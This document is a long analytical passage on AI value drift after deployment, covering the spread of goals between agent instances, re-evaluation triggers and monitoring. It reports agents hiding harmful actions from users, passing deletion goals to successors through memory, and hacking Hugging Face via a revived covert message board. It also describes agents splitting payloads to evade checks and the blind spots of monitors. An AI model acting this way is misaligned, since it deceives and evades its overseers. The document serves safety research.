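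The effect also depended on the setting. When agents ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Developers could not easily predict which models would be vulnerable. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of whether it put standing instructions above a user's request, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. Developers therefore have to test how a model handles another agent's unfinished work directly. Companies often split projects between cheaper and more expensive models, so such handovers should be common.

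### Low drift in simulated societies

Repeated conversation does not always change an agent much. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, to create about 1,200 simulated people. Each had a profile on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. These agents discussed topics such as retirement ages and automation in nearly 4,000 conversations. After each one, the software stored a summary of the conversation and any effect on the agent's values, then loaded it into the agent's next conversation. A language model then judged whether each agent's values over its whole history differed from those in its first two conversations.

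On the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of the agents running on GPT-4o drifted, compared with 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% on the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. On the more lenient measure, no model exceeded 2.4%. But from the start, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values clearly. Many agents assigned moderate values sounded traditional and concerned with survival. Most of the distortion therefore came from the models' existing tendencies rather than their conversations, which fits the view that trained values are hard to displace.

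This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. The values belonged to characters the models were playing, and a character's opinion about retirement is very different from a model's willingness to sabotage its work. The histories were also short, at about six conversations per agent. If drift continued at a constant rate, which nobody has tested, GPT-4o's 1.9% would become about 27% after 100 conversations, and Gemma's 6.4% would become about 66%.

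| Study | Cause of the change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Saebo and colleagues | Comments in code over 12 tasks | Gradual; GPT-5 mini went from obeying to breaking one instruction in all ten runs |
| Menon and colleagues | Taking over a drifting agent's work | Sharp at the handover for some models; none for GPT-5.1 under the same pressure |
| Atif and colleagues | About six conversations, with memory | Little drift in individuals (1.9% to 6.4%) |

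### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In November 2025, Joshua Clymer, Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal proposed a more general reason to expect drift. According to their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will tend to become misaligned as changes to it accumulate. They compare this with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Shuffling a sorted deck of cards almost never leaves it sorted, because the disordered arrangements vastly outnumber the sorted one. Similarly, if far more sets of values are bad than good, changes that favor neither kind will eventually lead to a bad set.

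A small model makes the assumptions visible. Suppose that good values consist of k separate commitments, such as reporting mistakes and asking before deleting files, and that the system is safe only while it has all of them. In each period, a commitment that holds fails with probability a, and one that has failed returns with probability b. If the commitments are independent, the long-run chance that all of them hold is

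(b/(a + b))^k

With ten commitments and equal chances of failure and repair, the system is safe only 0.1% of the time, as the entropy analogy suggests. If repair is 99 times as likely as failure, it is safe 90% of the time. The large number of bad states matters much less when repair is much more likely than failure.

Frozen weights provide such a pull. The law that entropy never decreases applies to isolated systems, and an agent that starts each session from the same weights is not isolated, because it is repeatedly reset. Operators can also delete bad notes. The hypothesis is more plausible for systems in which each change builds on the last, such as a model that trains on its own use or an agent with years of notes. Even then, a developer who tests every version can reverse the failures the tests detect, though the failures they miss would still accumulate.

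The analogy may also overstate how few states are safe. If the system stays safe with at least eight of the ten commitments, and repair is nine times as likely as failure, it is safe 93% of the time, compared with 35% if it needs all ten. Drift also does not look random in the experiments. The coding agents moved mostly towards security, and the simulated people moved mostly towards one corner of the value map. Change in a particular direction can be safer or more dangerous than random change, and counting the possible states does not show which.

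An economic simulation in Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) offers some support for the hypothesis. Its 100 agents follow short lists of written principles as they grow crops, trade, and decide how much of the resulting beer to send to humans and how much to use to expand their farms. A language model interprets the principles and revises them after each round to raise productivity. In the most successful version, the agents began with a rule to send humans at least half of their beer when their trading partners also shared, and they avoided partners who did not. Alignment still declined, and humans received 33% of the beer over the whole run. Chassang suggests that there are many more ways to depart from a meaningful principle than to return to it. But he built in both random overwriting of principles and a competitive advantage for selfish farms, so the simulation illustrates how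 drift could happen but not how often it does.

### How one instance could change many

In the entropy argument, each agent drifts on its own. Redwood Research's critique of the companies' risk reports concerns bad goals that one instance picks up during deployment and passes to others.

Alex Mallen, who wrote the critique, argues that this could require less ability than deceiving the evaluators from the start. A model that is misaligned at release has to behave well through most of its training and testing while it waits for an opportunity. An instance that adopts a bad goal in its third month of use had no such goal to conceal during testing.

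Epidemiologists use a similar calculation for infections. Let R be the average number of other instances to which an affected instance passes the goal before somebody stops it. If R is below 1, one original case leads to an average of

1/(1 − R)

affected instances, including the first. That is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain may die out early by chance or grow until it runs short of new instances. With an R of 2, the tenth round of transmission alone would reach about 1,000. Suppose that the original event happens once in a million sessions. A company that runs a million sessions has a 63% chance of at least one such event, although a test with 3,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. The developer would then depend on keeping R low.

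The argument requires that a model adopt the goal in rare cases, that the goal have a reason to spread and a channel to spread through, and that nobody notice. Tests could easily miss an event as rare as one in a million, but that does not mean it happens. Anthropic sees no reason to expect misalignment that appears only in certain contexts to be coherent, strategic or covert at current levels of ability. Nobody has published a clear case of a deployed model adopting an ambitious long-term goal by itself, so this first step remains the most speculative part of the argument.

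An instance with ambitious goals has much more reason to recruit others than one that only wants to finish its current task. The break-ins by Claude models seemed to come from wanting to finish a task, an aim that should spread less readily. Instances can also copy each other's behaviour without any of them meaning to spread it, as the hedge-fund handovers showed, but Redwood Research expects serious misconduct that spreads this way among current models to be fairly easy to notice.

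Channels already exist wherever agents share files, memory or messages. Mallen expects them to grow as companies let agents keep more information between sessions and see more of one another's work.

### Anthropic's reply and Mallen's answer

Anthropic addresses the failure to notice in section 5.5.3 of its April risk update. A misaligned instance of Claude Mythos Preview might pass on either the unusual text that caused its misalignment or a complex plan for several instances to carry out. Either would have to travel through code, internal messages or similar text, which automated monitors scan and employees often read. A model could try to encode the message, but Anthropic had found no sign of encoded reasoning in Mythos Preview's training, and recent models struggle to invent complex ciphers that monitors cannot read.

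Anthropic concludes that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, some person would probably come across it. If each of n instances gave the company an independent chance m of noticing, the chance that somebody notices would be

1 − (1 − m)^n

Even if m is only 1%, 300 affected instances would give a 95% chance of detection. Anthropic also expects early attempts to fail visibly. The first instance to try might not persuade enough others, or might cause misbehaviour that is easy to see, and the company could then prevent a repeat. Anthropic is less worried about spread over the public internet because few people outside the company had access to Mythos Preview, but this would not apply to a model on general release.

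Mallen largely accepts this for Mythos Preview but doubts that it will hold for more capable models. Early attempts would be a useful warning only if models made them at random moments. A misaligned instance that sees no good opportunity may not try, so attempts could cluster where they are most likely to succeed. Even if the company caught several, it might miss the next one.

The calculation is also weak because the chances of noticing are unlikely to be independent. If one note gets past a monitor because it looks like a normal project rule, 300 copies will probably get past the same monitor. The impatient engineer's instruction to stop asking before deleting things is a single ordinary sentence that wouldn't make anyone think of misalignment. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for long plans and strange prompts than for short notes like this one.

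### Passing a goal to a later agent

Das and colleagues tested whether a misaligned agent that cannot yet act on a goal would pass it to a well-behaved successor. Das did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent believes that a folder of documentation is dangerous and should be deleted, but it has no permission to delete files. The folder holds the team's only copy of its operating guides. The agent can write to a memory that survives the session. A second agent, with neutral instructions, later receives that memory, an unrelated task and permission to delete files. The researchers count the goal as having spread only if the first agent writes it down and the second carries it out.

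The researchers made the first agent misaligned through its instructions. One set stated the goal outright and sometimes suggested carrying it into later sessions. The other set described only the agent's beliefs and values and left it to work out what to do. The table gives the combined results for ten models. An eleventh, Claude Fable 5, refused or could not run most of the scenarios because of its provider's safeguards.

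| First agent's instructions | Successor carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| State the misaligned goal | 58% of runs |
| Describe misaligned values only | 18% of runs |
| Neutral | 0% of runs |
| State the goal, with an auditor screening each note | 27% of runs |

When the goal was stated, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When only values were given, it ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The neutral runs indicate that the tasks and the memory tool did not produce the behaviour by themselves. But the researchers used an automated search to find the misaligned instructions that worked best for each model and scenario, so the 18% does not estimate how often a model with slightly bad values would do this in practice. The study provides evidence about whether a goal can spread once an agent has it, but not about how often agents acquire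 such goals.

It also tests one step of spread, from one agent to its successor. The successor does not have to pass the goal on, so the results do not give a value for R. Das and colleagues cite related work on ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt, in which a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread.

Some of the notes lasted. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight, later sessions added a lot of other text to the memory, and five of the eight kept their rates close to the maximum throughout. Rates fell in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals. In one of those three, an intervening agent recognised the instruction as malicious and wrote a warning to the others. This is a small example of the repair that the Alignment Drift Hypothesis tends to leave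 out, and it worked best where the goal was plainly bad.

The auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, read each note before the software stored it and rejected those it judged adversarial. It too worked better against harmful goals, cutting their success rate from 48% to 14%. For goals that were undesirable only in context, such as softening an email that the user wanted sent word for word, it cut the rate only from 68% to 40%. Notes carrying those goals could look like ordinary policies or lessons, as the engineer's instruction would. Removing the memory tool lowered the rate further, but some agents then left the goal in ordinary files. For the combinations that the researchers could compare directly, the rate was 71% with no defence, 34% with the auditor and 11% without the memory tool.

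Testing a model on its own can also understate what it will do when given another model's notes. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own earlier notes in two of eight runs, but on notes from Gemini 3.6 Flash in all eight. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, tended not to write the goal down, but it complied once the goal was in memory.

The successors tried the harmful action in 72% of runs where circumstances allowed it and in 32% of runs where circumstances did not. This poor timing supports Anthropic's expectation that early attempts would be clumsy enough to notice. But in 53% of the runs where the action succeeded, the successors did not mention it to the user, so an operator who read only their reports would often have missed it.

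### Grok in July 2025

Redwood Research treats the "MechaHitler" episode as a case of a trait spreading during deployment. If so, the trait would have spread through the public internet. Grok replies to people publicly on X, so one instance can read what another has posted. When a strange remark attracts attention, more people ask about it, and their questions and Grok's earlier answers then enter the context of new replies.

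xAI gave a different emphasis in its apology that month. It blamed a change to the software around the model, in effect for about 16 hours, that had made Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The two explanations are compatible. The company changed the deployed state of every instance at once, and that change may have made it easier for the trait to pass from post to post. To measure how much of the episode was spread, someone would have to compare replies from instances that had seen the earlier posts with replies from instances that had not.

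The Grok case is good evidence that a model's instructions and inputs can quickly change its public character without any change to its weights. However, Grok had no apparent plan to recruit other instances.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI says a research model not intended for public release drove the incident. It also says most of its agents in training and evaluation are meant to be isolated from one another. The agents had nevertheless turned an internal service for installing software into a message board. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents from separate experiments trading hacking methods there over about two months.

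Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which summarises the investigations, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

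The spread of tactics alone could explain much of this. The agents were already trying to get a good score on the same kind of task, and an agent that would have cheated anyway needs only a working method from its peers. Claude Mythos 5 often took severely harmful actions in simulated runs without a message board, so similar agents facing similar obstacles can misbehave in similar ways without influencing one another.

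The agents' written reasoning suggests that they passed on more than methods. One agent quoted by Chassang recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but noted "peers doing it" and decided to continue. Another observed that its original exercise had turned into supporting work for the group. Later agents also accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the scoring worked. Chassang interprets this as the spread of memes, ideas that survive by being copied from mind to mind.

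The example of others seems to have weakened a restraint in at least one agent, changing what it was willing to do, although nothing indicates that the change would have lasted without the board in its context. Another agent read about the break-in, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, though some may have lacked the time or opportunity. Investigators could separate the causes by replaying the agents' transcripts with their peers' messages removed, much as Anthropic varied the history in its own incidents. If the agents still chose to attack outside systems, that would suggest the board had mainly supplied tactics, whereas if they held back, it had also changed their willingness.

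The board's founder behaved rather like the first agent in the experiments by Das and colleagues. According to Axios, it handed its accumulated work to a newer agent with more resources when its computing budget was running out, and the successor then assigned jobs to others. Nobody had instructed the founder to be misaligned. However, it passed on a way to beat the test it had been set, and beating a test is a much narrower aim than the lasting ambitions in Mallen's argument.

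The incident is most directly relevant to whether people notice. Hundreds of instances used a text channel over several days, and Anthropic expects somebody to come across the problem under those conditions. OpenAI's engineers once found the board and shut it down, but Nextgov reports that the agents brought it back. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it. However, Anthropic made its estimate for its own internal deployments and their monitors, while these agents were running in OpenAI's training and test environments.

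## When an evaluation should be repeated

When a developer learns of its agents' misconduct from the company they attacked, retesting them is too late to prevent the harm. To find out sooner, the developer would have to test the agents while nothing seemed wrong. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires such a test.

### What sets off a new test

Suppose the coding agent has just written down the impatient engineer's instruction to stop asking before it deletes things, and it obeys the note in every later session. The table shows how different triggers would respond to a sharp shift like this.

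| Trigger | Does the shift set it off? | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | No, but a test comes anyway | Half the interval on average |
| Added training or capability | Only if the shift came with enough training | Possibly endless for a frozen model |
| Change to the system | Only if the operator counts the cause as a change | None if the test comes before the change takes effect |
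| Incident | Only if the shift causes harm that somebody notices | Time until the harm, plus time to notice it |
| Measured drift | Yes, if the measure includes the changed behaviour | Time to collect enough observations |

Early on, companies adopted triggers based on training. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. These triggers suit abilities, which usually grow with training. But the single training step on 32 examples that made Bakman and colleagues' prepared models fail would barely increase effective compute, and the engineer's message involves no training at all.

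An operator who tests every change to the system before it takes effect can catch a harmful new prompt, but it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Switching on note-taking clearly counts. If every new note also counted, the agent would spend most of its time being tested, but if none did, the engineer's instruction would take effect untested.

An incident trigger works only if somebody notices the harm. The firm might notice a deleted file within a day, but agent B, which hides its mistakes, could go undetected for months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model's capability can therefore also delay the discovery of an incident.

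Measured drift is the only trigger that responds to the shift itself, and it can detect one quickly. If an agent used to ask before 95% of its deletions, the chance of two in a row without asking was 1 in 400. If that agent deletes files twice a week and stops asking, the change would be detectable in about a week. A company monitoring 10,000 such agents would need a stricter rule, since chance alone would produce about 25 false alarms a week.

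### What the companies and the EU require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, relies most on a regular schedule. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, each describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research.

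The rule for internal models comes closest to being triggered by a change in values, because a model can become riskier by acquiring worse goals as well as by becoming more capable. However, the 30-day period starts with Anthropic's determination, so somebody must already have found the problem.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by the company's existing safeguards report. Its examples are new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. Changes in deployment include "significant new features", so the framework could require a new assessment when OpenAI adds memory to an agent, but it would not require one each time the agent stores a new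 memory.

OpenAI's framework includes a model's values as a possible safeguard. The company may argue that a sufficiently capable model "consistently applies human values in novel settings". OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. A value shift would presumably count as such evidence, but here too someone would have to discover it first.

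In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages, from research to internal use to release, with a safety review before a model can advance. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so its tests examine values more closely. But reviews are prompted by a move to the next stage, and release is the last stage, so OpenAI depends on monitoring after that.

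Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. According to a third-party summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, version 3 called for a risk assessment when Google first released a new frontier model outside the company, and when a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025) added more capability levels to track in certain domains.

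The European Union's code for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to set their own evaluation triggers in a safety framework before they release a model, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a developer could choose a trigger based on changes in the model's values. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to a model's lifecycle and calls for continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a software firm that only runs an agent built on such a model has no duties under it, even if the agent accumulates notes.

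The three companies' own texts mostly tie repeat evaluations to capability, releases or scheduled dates, and incidents have prompted changes to the rules. The companies also examine values, but usually when something else prompts a test. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, must include alignment evaluations. One reason may be that capability is easier to write into a rule. OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it can build evaluations that measure the relevant capability, and there is no agreed scale for values.

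Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a trigger for repeating an evaluation has occurred. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers the risk reports valuable but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, similarly criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

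### How long a shift goes untested

If tests take place every 90 days and a shift is equally likely on any day, the system runs for an average of 45 days between the shift and the next test, compared with 3.5 days if tests are weekly. An agent that started deleting files without asking twice a week would do so about 13 times in 45 days. A shift that spreads would do more damage. If each affected instance changed two others a week later, one case would become 127 within six weeks.

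These averages assume that the next test catches the shift. If each test has an independent chance d of catching it, and tests are D days apart, the average delay is

D × (1/d − 1/2)

A test that runs every 90 days and catches half of all shifts detects a shift after an average of 135 days. A weekly test that catches only 5% takes about 137 days, so it would be no faster despite running nearly 13 times as often.

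In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to bring out a model's full abilities. Its policy's change log records that one round had finished three days after the three-month deadline and that the extra time had allowed better work (Anthropic, 2026). By the formula, testing less often can be the right choice. If doubling the interval from 90 to 180 days also doubled a test's chance of catching a shift, from 40% to 80%, the average delay would fall from 180 days to 135. But Anthropic made the change for tests of ability, and more time to prepare may help less with a shift that depends on one firm's notes.

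### Testing the system in use

The chance d will not be independent from one test to the next if the developer keeps running the same tests. A frozen model given the same inputs has the same probability of each output as before, so repeating a test makes the developer's existing estimate more precise. Repetition can also reveal that someone has replaced the model, but it cannot reveal a tendency that the test's scenarios do not bring out.

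To find the coding agent's new habit, the tester has to copy the deployed state, including its notes, prompts and tools, and give the copy a task that involves deleting files. Running the same task without the notes would show whether the notes cause the habit. The tester can then discard the copy, so the test leaves no trace in the agent's memory.

Replacing the model may not help, because the firm's software may load the old notes into the new version. The developer will test that version thoroughly before release, but tests that start with an empty memory would miss the notes' effect on it, just as they missed their effect on the old model.

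There are also far more deployed states than models. If 1% of a company's agents had shifted in a particular way, testers would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen agents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and about 300,000 if only one in 100,000 had shifted. They could start with the agents that have the longest notes or the widest permissions, but they would need some evidence that these are the most likely to shift. In the running example, the developer knows how to run the tests, but the software firm has the notes, which may contain confidential details of its code, so the two would have to agree on who tests what.

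### Changes between recorded releases

Even a careful record of releases can miss changes. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. Their checklist covered items such as conversation structure, delays and frozen video. The scores measure performance and provide little evidence about values, but evaluations of values are just as hard to keep current.

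The firm updated the live agent on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zhang and Esposito estimated how much the agent's reliability changed from week to week, on a scale where individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The weekly changes had a standard deviation of 0.075 over the whole period, and 0.086 excluding those that coincided with updates. The agent's reliability therefore changed about as much between updates as across them.

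The largest jump, of 0.34, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. Someone may have changed a setting that the code repository did not record, the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Zhang and Esposito could not tell which from the data. Once they also excluded that jump, they found no clear evidence of further unexplained movement, so the result depends heavily on one event at one firm. Even so, a trigger based on the firm's record of releases could have missed the biggest change of the period.

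A change of reviewers could also hide a change in the agent. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer did, so the raw average stayed almost flat even though the agent improved by 0.53 after correction for the reviewers. A more lenient reviewer could likewise hide a decline. If a language model grades the tests, replacing it with a newer version is also a change of reviewer.

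The checklist also missed something that reviewers noticed in a version of the agent the firm was trying out before release. Their overall impressions fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely changed. Rerunning the checklist every day would not have revealed whatever the reviewers disliked.

### Drift bounds, update logs and expiry dates

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed some remedies in January 2026, using the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, its refusals weaken as users push back, and it learns more about exploitation from security researchers with legitimate questions, so the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use.

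The Initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of their tested state and re-evaluating them automatically if they drift too far. Developers would also keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use, and evaluators would say how long their results remain valid. The Initiative does not present any of these ideas as fully developed.

Distance between weights is a poor measure for a drift bound. In the two-weight network described earlier, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes none of the outputs. One training step from (10, 0.1) then doubles the output, although the weights move only about a ninetieth as far. A bound on weights would flag the harmless change and allow the dangerous one. It would also register no drift in an agent with frozen weights and six months of notes, even though the notes could have changed its behaviour. The bound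 would have to apply to behaviour instead, and evaluators would have to decide what to measure.

Logs are more useful for tracking changes to an agent's notes than changes to its weights. An operator can read each note and see when the agent wrote it, whereas a log of training data does not show how the data changed the model. But the firm in Zhang and Esposito's study had a detailed log of code changes, and it did not explain the biggest jump. A log therefore has to cover settings, suppliers and memory as well as code.

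The study also gives one way to set an expiry date. Let P be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the estimate of the agent's reliability just after a test, and q the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. If the firm cares about a change of size C, the test stops being informative after about

(C² − P)/q weeks

For Zara, P was about 0.003 and q about 0.0074. The largest change around a release was 0.20, which gives a period of about five weeks, but the uncertainty in q makes any period from one to 21 weeks plausible. The formula also treats movement as gradual, although Zara's movement came mostly in a few steps.

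A sharp value shift calls for a different calculation. If the chance of one is h per week and the acceptable total risk is ε, a certificate should expire after about ε/h weeks. With h at one in 10,000 and ε at 0.1%, that is ten weeks. Nobody has a good estimate of h for a frontier model, so any expiry date for an alignment assessment is largely a guess. A rough date may still be better than none, because someone then has to repeat the evaluation.

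### Safety cases that change after release

A new test result may affect only some parts of a safety case. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose software to track which parts are affected. Their approach, borrowed from work on self-driving cars, would link the claims in a safety case to measurable indicators. When an indicator moved outside its agreed range, developers would know which claims to review.

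Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on an argument about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can measure that ability again with new tests. For an alignment argument, they would need an indicator of when the persistence assumption was failing. The number of times an agent deletes files without asking might serve for one narrow tendency, but software cannot update a claim that has no known indicator.

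Safety engineers have a broader complaint, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model at the moment of deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries such as nuclear power and aerospace develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system goes out of service. They warn of "paper safety", in which people use a document to approve a decision without scrutiny. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence.

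The criticism is somewhat unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who want auditors to keep checking a safety case after approval. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI literature includes monitoring after release, and their point about development is stronger. A team designing the coding agent could have asked at the start what might happen if an angry user dictated a note. It might have decided that notes expire after a month, or that no note can cancel a request for confirmation. The safety case would then include the reason for each rule, and removing a rule would require a new assessment.

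This approach works best for hazards that designers can foresee. Engineers understand well why metal parts fail, but AI developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. A safety case that covers a model's whole life would still need tests to find hazards that nobody foresaw during design.

### The costs of testing again

Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to test. If testing errors are small, the best interval in weeks is approximately

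√(2c/(κq))

where c is the cost of a round of tests, q is again the weekly drift, and κ (kappa) is the loss that the firm suffers from each unit of uncertainty. A round that costs four times as much should come half as often. A system that drifts four times as fast needs twice as many tests. Zhang and Esposito could not observe c or κ for their firm, so they did not calculate its best interval. For catastrophic harm, κ would be enormous, which is an argument for spending heavily on tests. Continuous checking has its own price. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that its models need.

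Tests are also useless if nobody acts on them. Findings about Zara arrived every two weeks, but the live agent changed only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm may have had enough information but too little capacity for repairs, although a policy of infrequent releases would have produced the same pattern. A harmful note should be quicker to fix, since an operator can delete it the same day. A shift in the weights might require the developer to withdraw the model, and a company should decide in advance which results would make it do so.

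Repeated tests have another drawback for a system that keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the tests would become part of what the system learns from, so it might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. CodeBot might learn to recognise formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Its scores would then improve while its conduct in normal use got worse.

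Testers can largely prevent a system from learning from an evaluation by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test transcripts out of later training. But the developer's choice of which versions to release can have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of candidate versions have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of those. If the developer releases only versions that pass, about 2% of the released versions will have the tendency. If the test misses the same versions every time, repeating it won't catch any of them.

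New tests would have a better chance. A developer could keep some in reserve and use each only once, but it would have to keep inventing realistic situations. A lower score on a new test might mean that the model had changed, or only that the test was harder. Running the old and new tests on the same version of the model would help to tell these explanations apart, much as Zhang and Esposito separated a change in the agent from a change of reviewer.

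## Monitoring behaviour during deployment

Every test a developer invents depends on a guess about what the system will encounter. Monitoring needs no such guess because it examines what the system does in situations that actually arise. A program that reads the coding agent's commands could detect the first deletion the agent made without asking, even if nobody had imagined an impatient engineer dictating a note. Monitoring is also continuous, so how soon the new habit is discovered depends on when the agent acts on it, not on when the next test is scheduled.

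Anthropic's April risk update describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after several contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not catch the model, but the company's monitoring detected the bugs. The researchers had not trained the model to hide what it was doing, so a more secretive one might have got past both.

### Reviewing an action or stopping it

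Some monitors review what a system has already done, and others check an action before it runs. A reviewer working after the fact has time to read the whole transcript. If the coding agent has deleted a file that the firm had backed up, the reviewer can restore the file, remove the note and look for the same note in other agents' memories. But the reviewer can't make a password secret again after an agent has posted it on a public website. Anthropic accepts that review after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

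A check before the action can prevent even the first harm. However, it has to be fast, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. It can also miss harm that an agent assembles from steps that each look innocent. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI coding agent that split the construction of a payload into small pieces so that no single piece looked wrong, then switched to an approach that complied with its constraints. Someone who read the steps together would have been more likely to recognise the plan. OpenAI found that its prompt had encouraged the behaviour, and rewording the prompt made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

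Blocking an action also leaves its cause in place. If a check stops the coding agent from deleting a folder, the engineer's note is still in the agent's memory, and the agent will probably try again in the next session. The operator has to investigate the blocked action to get more than temporary protection.

Anthropic tested its monitors on the behaviour seen in its hacking incidents, and its new live blocking monitors caught that behaviour reliably. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the filters that screen autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. These results may overstate how well the live monitors work, since Anthropic built them after it knew about the first three incidents. In the same review, a model's stated reasoning misled one monitor.

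### The chance of catching an act

Let c be the chance that a monitor reviews a bad act and recognises it as bad. If each act is caught or missed independently, the chance of catching at least one of n acts is 1 − (1 − c)^n. When c is 25%, the chance is 25% for a single act and 94% for ten. On average, the monitor misses three acts before catching one. A firm can tolerate three missed acts if each deletes a file it has backed up, but not if any one of them could do permanent damage. Monitoring of this quality is therefore suited to repeated, recoverable harm and offers little protection against a single act that does irreversible harm.

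The 94% figure falls if the monitor tends to miss the same kind of act every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of act at all, and that if it can, it has a 50% chance of catching each one. Each act still has a 25% chance of detection, but the chance of catching at least one of ten acts is only about 50%.

Monitors do have such blind spots. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, which caught 14 of 15 attacks devised by models but roughly none of the attempts that used the best human strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find the weak points, because it knows little about the monitors and gets no feedback on failed attempts. Monitors can also miss more in long transcripts. On one hard benchmark, a monitor caught 87% of cases, but only 32% once researchers had surrounded each with 400,000 tokens of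 harmless text. Anthropic notes that this test resembles its own system less closely, because its monitors run many times over a single transcript.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would rarely strike exactly once. If it attacks at each of n good opportunities with independent probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it approaches 37% as n grows. For large n, that leaves about a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or more than once, but most of that is the chance that it never attacks. At this rate, a model that attacks at all attacks exactly once in about 58% of cases. After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only if the model would make more than about 1.3 attacks on average. The argument gives some reassurance about the overall risk, but it does not establish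 that a first attack will usually be followed by another that the monitor could catch.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor

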